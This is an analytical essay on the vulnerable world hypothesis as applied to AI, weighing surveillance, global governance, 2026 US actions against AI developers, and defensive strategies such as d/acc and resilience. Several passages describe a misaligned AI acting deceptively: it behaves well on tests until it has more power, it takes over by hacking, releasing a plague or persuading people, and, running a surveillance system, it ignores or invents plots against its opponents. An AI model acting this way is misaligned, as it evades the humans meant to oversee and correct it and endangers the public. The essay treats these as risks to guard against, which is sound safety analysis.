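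Employees can also put pressure on a company without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. But other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Employees also do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him. Employees may also lose influence as AI systems do more of the research.

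Staying also has less visible drawbacks. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic people to make AI more capable. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, suspects that jobs, funding and status lead too many people to cooperate with the companies. Junior safety researchers, for example, may hesitate to criticize a company they hope to join. Advice to stay therefore often comes from people who benefit from it, though Bengio also benefits if people leave.

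### Who builds it?

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone are presumably less willing to help build it. Suppose half of 1,000 qualified researchers are worried, and a company can attract one in five of the worried and three in five of the others. It will have 400 employees, a quarter of whom are worried. If its leaders ask the staff whether a system is safe, they will hear a more reassuring answer than the whole profession would give.

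The available evidence doesn't show such a clear pattern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Hubinger's estimate is at least as high. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, said that more senior employees at AI companies are more concerned. The comparison is weak because people who speak publicly about the danger may be more worried than their colleagues.

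Companies may instead be selecting people who are worried but will do the work anyway. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race will continue and try to make their own part as safe as possible. Companies are selected too, since one that stops out of caution soon falls behind and leaves the most advanced systems to those that carried on.

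## Could surveillance and global governance do more harm than they prevent?

Universal surveillance and a world government could easily do more harm than they prevent if the danger is misaligned AI. Neither would reliably reveal a hidden defect in an AI system, and together they could help a tyranny last indefinitely. The case against narrower controls, such as inspecting data centres, is much weaker. Bostrom accepts many of his critics' worries, so they disagree mainly about how much weight to give them.

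### One reason among several

Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and governance, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it. He notes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that people who thought everything they said was recorded might become bland and guarded. A world government could become a remote, sluggish bureaucracy. But better policing could also reduce crime, and global institutions could prevent wars and help the poor.

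The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom's work, objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) to Bostrom's remark that the drawbacks of governance are already well known. In his view, anyone who looks for its overlooked benefits should also look for its overlooked drawbacks. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and argues that it is easy to imagine an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent and another that it would cause, but very hard to weigh one against the other. He would rather make institutions work better, so that people could have the benefits with fewer drawbacks.

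Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there is a one-in-five chance that the hypothesis is true of AI. Suppose also that strong governance would lower the chance of devastation from 95 to 40 per cent if the hypothesis is true, and would prevent nothing if it is false. Governance then removes 11 percentage points of risk (a fifth of 55). If permanent tyranny would be as bad as devastation, governance is worth having only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than that. But if the danger is a hidden defect and governance lowers the chance of devastation only from 95 to 94 per cent, the limit is 0.2 points. Nobody can estimate the risk of tyranny that precisely, which is roughly Hanson's complaint.

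### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

Hanson also doubts that technology is steadily making it easier for small groups to do enormous damage. In 2018, many people in the technology industry were saying this about guns, germs, planes and hacking, but he had not yet seen a data series that showed it for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. One arsonist could burn down much of an ancient city, so the claim is less absurd than it sounds.

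Hanson also cites Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

One reader replied to Hanson that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. The same is true of AI, because a model that cost a billion dollars to train costs almost nothing to copy. Bostrom could also reply that a black ball would break the trend. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the trend in the damage individuals can do would look reassuring until somebody published the recipe. That is a fair point, but it also means no historical record could count against the hypothesis, so its defenders need some other reason to believe it.

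Hanson's evidence matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, and so for the proposal to watch everyone. It matters much less for a race between states, which needs only a few powerful actors. Sandberg's index suggests that those actors' destructive power has grown enormously. There is now direct evidence of small failures from misaligned AI, though none comes close to Bostrom's threshold. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) examines the hypothesis's assumptions and the benefits and drawbacks of worldwide surveillance, and concludes that such surveillance is not currently a good idea.

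### Could a tyranny become permanent?

Tyrannies have usually ended through revolts, coups, lost wars or the death of a ruler. Good enough surveillance could stop the revolts and coups, and a world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to. Even the ruler's death might change little if AI systems kept enforcing the old orders. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that, under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, a stable regime of this kind would itself be an existential catastrophe.

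Starting out as a democracy offers only some protection. The same paper quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who found that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. Harsh surveillance might also radicalize people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual it was meant to control.

Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in every home. Even if officials switched them on only with a warrant and obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and might eventually come under the control of people who were panicking, malicious or overconfident. This risk accumulates over time, like the risk from repeated AI deployments. If a surveillance system has a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently coming under such people's control, the chance over a century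 is 63 per cent.

The first of Bostrom's two answers is structured transparency, which divides control among several independent parties. He admits in a note that a well-intentioned project could still go wrong. Someone might subvert it while it was being built, its flaws might appear only after years of normal use, or people elsewhere might copy it without the same safeguards.

Bostrom's second answer is that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Suppose a system built now has a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and one built during a crisis has a 20 per cent chance. If building now would remove the need to build later, it is safer only when a crisis is more than 25 per cent likely. The argument also assumes that the system's builders would still control it when the crisis came. Bostrom adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might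 be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats. Surveillance protects less well against misaligned AI, so that risk is harder to justify here.

### Fear as an excuse

Some critics think the hypothesis itself is dangerous because governments could use it to justify emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that Bostrom's remedies could be useful to an authoritarian state. They don't accept that his paper is only a thought experiment. The paper appeared in a policy journal, and he presented the idea in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views.

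The 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk* describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking powers that they then keep. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support much of the country's surveillance network. Nuclear weapons, the closest precedent for an existential threat, led the United States to give one person the power to launch them and to surround them with secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this made anyone safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers to use, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The finding is only a correlation, but it weakens the case for emergency powers.

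They also argue that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The organizations most likely to create a catastrophe, which they call the "Agents of Doom", are often the armies, powerful states and huge technology companies that control the surveillance. This concern applies to AI too. OpenAI, for example, is developing some of the most dangerous systems and has agreed to supply models for classified US government networks.

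Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution", because he declines to say whether such measures would be desirable overall. Their concern about how others might use his paper is better founded. He writes in his summary of policy implications that some scenarios would need worldwide surveillance before the dangerous technology exists, and a hurried official might read only that summary.

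Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than build the Panopticon, and they point to the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. But a ban on training powerful AI would also need inspectors, penalties and probably some limits on research, so it would still require state power, though that power would affect far fewer people. Cremer and Kemp also want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on such measures before governments adopt them, which is a useful test of whether a measure has the overwhelming public support that Bostrom's argument assumes.

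The philosopher Émile Torres makes a broader attack on longtermism, the view that the very long-term future matters most. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres argues that if the future could contain an astronomical number of happy people, almost any present harm might seem justified to protect it. Torres also argues that Bostrom has kept both pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options. A later essay in the New Statesman compares longtermism with utopian movements that became violent, which combined a vision of paradise with the belief that the end can justify the means.

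Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* answers that longtermists don't have to support mass surveillance. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accuses Torres of mistaking the premises of people's thought experiments for their beliefs. The ordinary version of the vulnerable world hypothesis also doesn't depend on the distant future. Its threshold is a disaster that kills over a billion people, so someone who cared only about people alive today could accept the whole argument. Torres's criticism is therefore stronger against longtermism than against the hypothesis, but the worry about leaders who take such arguments literally applies to both.

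*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that stories of existential risk from AI help justify putting the technology under the control of a few people and distract from present harms. Some companies certainly benefit from appearing to be the only ones that can be trusted with AI. But a warning can be true even if somebody benefits from it, and a developer that exaggerated the danger would also invite regulation.

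### One authority, one mistake

Bostrom himself warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no other country would be left to show a better way. From 1948 until the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko. Geneticists abroad carried on, and their results made Lysenko's errors increasingly hard to deny. If the Soviet government had ruled the whole world, those errors might have lasted much longer.

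Bostrom concedes in note 47 that strong surveillance powers might make leaders either more or less prone to Type-0 mistakes. With AI, such a mistake might be deploying a system with a hidden defect. He also allows that one of his remedies could undermine the other, for instance if global coordination made effective national policing less likely.

Surveillance and global governance could lead to more mistakes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes research in which people changed their behaviour because they thought someone might be watching, whether or not anyone was. An engineer who wore a recording device all day might hesitate to say that the government's favourite system looked wrong, although the recordings would also make it harder for a manager to suppress a warning. Outsiders also find errors that insiders miss, as Tegmark and Bostrom did when they noticed the gap in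 the safety argument for the New York collider.

The number of decision-makers matters less than the rule they follow. The table compares three arrangements, assuming, as in the earlier example, that each decision-maker has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful system.

| Chance of a wrong deployment | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
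| Five developers, any of which may deploy | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| One authority | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Five reviewers, each with a veto | 0.01% | 1.5% | 16% |

The best argument for a single authority is that it is safer than a free-for-all. Reviewers who each have a veto are far safer still, provided they don't all make the same mistake. Five officials who relied on one laboratory's tests, or owed their jobs to one president, would be little better than one official. Cremer and Kemp cite research by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups solved problems better than less diverse groups whose members were individually more accurate. In the table, diversity moves a group from the right-hand column towards the left.

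Vetoes can also block beneficial systems. If a system were as beneficial as the one in the example is harmful, a single authority would approve it 84 per cent of the time, while all five reviewers would approve it only 42 per cent of the time. Whether requiring unanimity is too cautious depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a delay.

A similar tension appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which warns that whoever controls superintelligence might seize power even if the AI is aligned. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This would make tyranny less likely, but if every party could also train and deploy its own systems, more of them might do so recklessly. However, parties could have access to a finished model without the right to build a stronger one,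 and several countries could jointly decide whether to deploy a system.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers what would happen after a successful US national project to build superintelligence, although it warns that racing to build it would probably go very badly. It asks how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would be enough to keep the world stable, and suggests that the government could leave the question to its superintelligent systems. It also lists how to avoid authoritarianism as an unsolved problem. Leaving both questions to the AI would make sense only if people had already established that it was aligned, because if they were wrong, a misaligned AI would be designing the safeguards.

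### Surveillance that runs on AI

Suppose the AI interpreting the Panopticon's eight billion video feeds wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day. Freedom officers would receive 80,000 false alarms a day, mixed in with alerts about real plots. If they checked the same share of alerts as Anthropic's staff do, about one in 2,000, they would review about 40 of the false alarms, and the software would in effect decide the rest.

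The government would already have given a misaligned system in that position access to every home and perhaps to police drones, so the system would not have to escape or seize power. It could ignore some plots, invent others and describe its opponents as terrorists. Human police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, which has helped end several dictatorships. Automated police would refuse only if their training had made them do so, and a defect in that training could affect all of them at once.

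A defender of surveillance could propose using simpler AI. Gaining power would not obviously help software that only labels objects in a video, and several independently built systems could check one another. Together, these measures would reduce the danger considerably. But simpler software would miss more plots, so officials would be tempted to replace it with AI that could understand people's plans and act without waiting for an officer. Companies already face the same temptation with AI agents.

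*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term "existential safety system" for a partly autonomous organization whose main purpose is to protect the public from existential risks. It warns that such systems create opportunities to misuse power, by accident or on purpose. Without them, though, people might have to accept more danger or give up valuable activities that need such protection to be safe.

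The objection is weakest against monitoring computing power. Electricity meters, chip registers and inspectors need little AI, and none of them gives a machine control over people. If the AI interpreting the readings failed, inspectors might miss a secret training run, but nobody would gain the means to run a police state.

### How governments used their power in 2026

Two disputes in the United States give some idea of how a state might use stronger powers over AI. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's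 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

This was encouraging because it suggested that a government could quickly take a model off the market if inspectors found a dangerous defect after its release, without watching the whole population or waiting for a world government. But the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Outsiders therefore have little chance of catching its mistakes or telling whether officials treat all companies alike.

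The other dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

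An army might understandably not want a supplier that could change or restrict its software during a war, and nobody has elected Anthropic to decide what the army may do. But if a model turned out to be misaligned, its developer would be among those best able to notice and correct the problem. A state that treats this ability only as a threat removes a check on its own mistakes.

Divided power did offer some protection. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The company could also ask the full appeals court to rehear its case, although the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Under a single world authority without independent courts, it would have had no independent body to appeal to.

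Officials did not need the vulnerable world hypothesis to justify their actions in either dispute, because they already had export-control and procurement laws. The government also did not consistently use its power in favor of caution. It made Anthropic withdraw models from customers and, in the same year, penalized the company after it tried to limit how the army could use its models. Bostrom's remedies would make governments much better at stopping dangerous deployments, but they would also make it harder for a developer to refuse a dangerous deployment that the government wanted.

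## Could better defences replace control of the technology?

Better defences could replace some of the control that Bostrom's remedies involve, but probably not all of it. They are most useful when a misaligned AI would have to cause harm through known channels, such as disease or cyberattacks, and least useful when the AI plans better than the people defending against it. They also appeal politically because vaccines and secure computers protect people without giving a government the power to watch them.

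### The order of inventions

Bostrom endorses differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He argues that this can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of inventions still matters. He wants scientists to avoid laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and to work instead on tools that detect disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes.

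Suppose a dangerous technology arrives five years before the defence against it, and each year without the defence carries a 10 per cent risk of devastation. The risk over the five years is 41 per cent. If governments delay the technology by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk to 10 per cent. But if no defence is possible, the delay only postpones the danger, and the risk over the first 30 years after the technology arrives is 96 per cent.

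Bostrom thinks the principle is not enough on its own, because a protective technology may be much harder to develop than the destructive one, and the destructive one may keep its advantage even when both are mature. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack.

With AI, it is also hard to speed up defence without speeding up attack. A model that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing them and exploiting them. Developers can still choose who gets the model first, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

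### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a broader political programme. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) was a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but doubts that the pursuit of profit will produce the right kinds. He calls his alternative d/acc, or defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He wants people to build technologies that favour defence and don't require a powerful central authority. He thinks these two aims support each other and gives Switzerland as an example, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade.

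Buterin's update, *d/acc* (2025), replies directly to Bostrom's "freedom tag", objecting that the central authority is often itself the source of the danger. Buterin points out that research funded by major governments may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne.

He illustrates his alternative with a story about a new virus in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already helped to stop two outbreaks. Within a day of scientists sequencing the new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Most buildings filter their air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak ends within two months. The arithmetic is plausible. If filters cut the number of people each infected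 person would infect from five to two, and 60 per cent of infected people infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the disease dies out. These defences would work without anyone knowing who released the virus, or whether a person or an AI designed it.

Buterin applies the same approach to an AI takeover. He expects an AI to hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another, and he proposes a defence against each. But a misaligned system might do something else, such as earn money legally and hire people, or use weapons that an army had already put under its control.

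The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. Some AI safety researchers expected human-level AI within three years and superintelligence three years after that, which would leave too little time to rebuild the world's hospitals and computer networks. He therefore considers two forms of control. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. A power company liable for the damage would have a strong reason to secure its computers.

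The other is a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To keep working, industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from all of three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The approval would cover every chip or none, so a government could not exempt its own army, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. This cleverly addresses a real weakness of safety laws. But giving three international bodies the power to switch off most of the world's AI is a form of global governance, though a much narrower one than Bostrom describes.

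### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a different case for defence. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and they expect people to stay in control of it. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and keep working.

They divide resilience policies into four groups. The first protects democratic foundations such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds expertise, for example by funding research and hiring technical staff in government. The third includes early warning systems, incident reports and help for defenders who want to use AI. The fourth promotes competition, openly published models and a variety of regulators.

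Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three groups would help whatever happens, but they admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is possible with separate regulators, because a government can merge them again, but not with published models, because nobody can recall them.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few organizations. If that limit failed because someone stole a model or training became cheap, a society that had relied on it would have few other protections. They also warn against depending on one product, citing the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that published models are only months behind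 the best private ones. They conclude that restrictions can provide a few months' delay at most, and that governments should use that time to improve defences.

Most of this argument concerns misuse, but Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the main defences against misalignment are the same. They also doubt that anyone would give a badly misaligned system important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before then. This is a good reply to stories about machines that take orders too literally, but a much weaker one to the concern that a system could recognise tests and behave well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", but no one has solved it yet.

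They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled whether it would. The comparison supports doing research but not waiting for the results before preparing, since governments would have had to prepare before the astronomers finished if the asteroid had been due in six months.

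Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They treat alignment as one defence among many and resilience as the most neglected. They also report that expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research, although agents have improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check.

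If that gap lasts, it is reassuring about long and subtle plots, but much less so about hacking, because an agent can tell at once whether it has broken into a computer. Slow organizations also make defence harder because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for institutions to adopt a new technology. A hospital that takes two years to replace its software will be slow to adopt both useful AI and protections against AI attacks.

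### Proving that software is secure

Cybersecurity provides some of the best evidence that defenders can keep up. In the early days of the web, teenagers could bring down leading commercial sites. Companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with strange inputs, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

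AI can strengthen this kind of testing. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that Google has built language models into the fuzzers it uses on open-source software, making them better at finding potential flaws. But testing tries only some of the inputs a program might receive, whereas formal verification proves that the program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Formal verification used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI can speed it up by writing the proofs, and Buterin counts formal verification among the improving technologies that make much better cybersecurity possible.

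This method is especially attractive when people can't be sure an AI is aligned. A simple, separate program checks each proof, so a misaligned model could not easily pass off a false one. People still have to make sure the proof covers the right property, because a program proven never to crash may still send a patient's records to the wrong person. Proofs about software also can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

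Most software in use also has no such proofs. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its adoption is advancing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Operators may therefore be adding weaknesses faster than researchers can remove existing ones.

### How defence works against each type

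When the danger is a hidden defect (Type-0), defence has an advantage over inspection because it can work even if nobody has noticed the defect. A well-protected power grid keeps out a misaligned AI system that passed all its safety tests just as effectively as it keeps out a terrorist, unless the grid's operators use that same system to protect it.

Defence is also a suitable response to small groups that recklessly modify a published model. Their systems would usually be some months behind the best ones, so defenders could use stronger models to find and repair weaknesses first. Defence is a suitable response to Type-1 attackers too. Bostrom suggests, for example, that laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of owning machines to make it, which would stop some dangerous orders no matter who placed them.

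In a race between states (Type-2a), the most dangerous system might also be the most capable in the world, so nobody would have a better one to defend with. Defence can also make such a rivalry worse. A superpower that could shoot down every enemy missile could safely attack first, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Vaccines and secure software are less threatening than missile defences, particularly if rivals share them.

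It is unclear what a defence against gradual disempowerment (Type-2b) would be, because there is no attack to repel. A free press and strong unions might slow people's loss of influence, but they might lose influence too once employers and governments no longer needed people. Using AI agents for a company's security could also add to the problem, because it delegates another task to AI.

### Who would pay?

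Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose securing a piece of free software would cost $5 million and save each of 1,000 companies $20,000. The total benefit is $20 million, but no company would pay $5 million to save $20,000. The companies could share the cost, but each would do better to let the others pay.

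In his notes on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nielsen says that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem. He considers it a deeper version of the alignment problem, in which the market must be aligned. He suggests an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax. Governments can measure carbon dioxide emissions, but nobody knows how to measure the danger of a model that has not yet done any harm. Published models complicate the tax further, because they may also bring large benefits that their developers are not paid for.

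Subsidies may be easier to introduce than penalties. Buterin once advised a scheme that used donations to decide how to fund public projects. He proposed that people could also pay a dollar to take money away from a project they thought harmful, but many participants hated the idea. Philanthropy can provide some of the funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI".

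Governments also underinvest in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. Such an order also puts the burden on the company that created the risk, which many people find more satisfying than resilience measures such as better ventilation in schools.

### When would defence be enough?

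Defence alone would be enough only if it stopped nearly every attack. Suppose three independent layers of defence each stop 90 per cent of attacks, so that one attack in 1,000 succeeds. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 1 per cent with ten attacks, but about 63 per cent with 1,000. An AI system that could copy itself might easily make that many. It might also find one method that defeats all three layers, in which case they would offer little more protection than a single layer.

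The defences would also have to be ready in time. Nielsen notes that people have usually allowed new technologies and dealt with problems as they appeared, and that this has worked thousands of times. This approach fails if the first serious problem is one we can't recover from. Experts may not see a sudden advance coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives".

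Anyone who relies on defence alone is assuming something like Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, which is meant to hold even in the semi-anarchic default condition. But that hypothesis concerns only the extinction of civilization, so it sets a lower standard for safety than Bostrom's threshold. If AI were bound to kill two billion people but the survivors could always rebuild, the Friendly World and Vulnerable World Hypotheses would both be true. Defences that only prevented extinction would therefore not be enough.

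The defenders' AI would have to be at least roughly as capable as the attacker's and free of the same flaw. Defenders are most likely to have such an AI when the attacker is using an old model, and least likely when the newest model is misaligned. In that second case, someone would need to limit what the model could do until defenders caught up, as Buterin's soft pause is meant to. He calls both the pause and liability temporary measures because he expects anything that takes a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.
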